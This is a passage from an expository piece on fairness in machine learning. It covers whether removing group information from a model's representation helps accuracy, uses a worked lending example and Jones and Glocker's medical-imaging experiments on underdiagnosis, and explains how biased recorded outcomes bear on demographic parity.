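Both arguments assume that an ordinary network stores nothing irrelevant to Y. Real networks often store irrelevant information, as the one-to-one layers discussed earlier show. An encoder can remove irrelevant information about the group without harm, which may help a producer who worries about what later users will do. The result therefore concerns the accuracy of one predictor, as the 2024 paper's title indicates, not control over other people's decisions.

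Removing S can improve predictions if the link between group and outcome disappears after training. Suppose a lender trains a model on the population above, then uses the same model in a region where the chance of repaying is 0.35 + 0.4U in both groups. In the first region, predictions from S and U have an average logarithmic loss 0.082 bits lower than predictions from U alone. In the second, their loss is 0.090 bits higher.

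### Evidence from medical images

Jones and Glocker used scans and photographs of patients to test when removing group information helps. They first measured how well a classifier could identify each patient's group.

| Images | Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Sex | 0.64 |
| Retina | Age | 0.81 |
| Skin | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin | Age | 0.80 |
| Skin | Skin type | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | Age | 0.92 and 0.93 |
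| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | Race | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays (two datasets) | Sex | 0.98 and 0.99 |

They then simulated underdiagnosis by relabelling 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. For each combination of dataset and attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on correct labels. The altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the group was hard to identify (AUC below 0.9), but the underdiagnosed group tended to lose more accuracy where it was easier to identify.

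A model can apply a different standard to each group only if the image reveals the group. Suppose the groups are equally large and an image indicates a 60% chance of disease. If a quarter of the positive cases in one group are mislabelled as negative, the recorded chance is 45% in that group and 60% in the other. A model that can identify the group learns both figures, so at a cut-off of 50% it misses the disease in the underdiagnosed group. If it cannot identify the group, it learns the average, 52.5%, and diagnoses patients in both groups.

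In a further experiment, Jones and Glocker compared ordinary training with methods that remove group information. They simulated three sources of bias, which were differences between groups in how disease looks in the images, in base rates, and in labelling. They tested on unbiased data, and each result combined three random seeds for each source. The methods did better relative to ordinary training when the group was easier to identify, raising accuracy for the disadvantaged group without lowering it for the other. When the group was hard to identify, they made predictions substantially worse for both groups.

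The results also varied greatly across the three sources of bias, so the combined figures do not show that removing group information corrects biased labels in particular.

### If the recorded outcomes are biased

Every measure of accuracy and separation in this section relies on recorded outcomes. Lechner and colleagues regard perfectly accurate decisions as fair, and give the example of convicting all criminals and nobody else, but court data record arrests and convictions, not crimes. Jones and Glocker describe a similar problem in medicine, where a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in some languages than in others.

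This gives a defence of demographic parity. Suppose that in the lending population, 30 of every 100 people in group 0 repaid but the lender recorded a default, and that this share is the same for people with and without a steady job. The true chance of repaying is then 0.5 + 0.4U in both groups, and both true base rates are 70%. The table shows how two of the earlier decision rules perform against the recorded and the true outcomes, with group 0 first.

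| Rule | Measured against | True-positive rates | False-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if U = 1 | Recorded outcomes | 75% and 64% | 33% and 17% |
| Approve if U = 1 | True outcomes | 64% and 64% | 17% and 17% |
| Equal error rates on the records | Recorded outcomes | 71% and 71% | 31% and 31% |
| Equal error rates on the records | True outcomes | 61% and 71% | 16% and 31% |

The invariant layer T = U now satisfies separation as well as independence, and it loses no accuracy, because S adds no information about who really repays. The rule that equalised the recorded error rates refuses more repayers in group 0, the group that the records already disadvantaged. Zhao and Gordon's bound still holds for the recorded outcomes, but some of the errors it counts are correct decisions about people whose outcomes were recorded wrongly.

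The defence works only if biased records account for the whole difference in base rates. If the records were wrong for 10 of every 100 people in group 0, the true base rates would be 50% and 70%. Approving everyone with a steady job would then give true-positive rates of 70% and 64%, and under any rule with equal approval rates, the two groups' true error rates would add up to at least 20 percentage points. In medicine, if one group actually has more disease, requiring equal rates of diagnosis means missing disease in that group or overdiagnosing the other.

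The lender cannot tell from its data which account is right, because accurate records of a real 30-point difference and biased records where no real difference exists would produce the same distribution of S, U and recorded Y. Every estimate of accuracy, I(T;S) or I(T;S|Y) is therefore the same in both cases. Jones and Glocker conclude that any method for reducing bias depends on assumptions about how the data arose, including a moral judgement about which influences of group membership a model should preserve.
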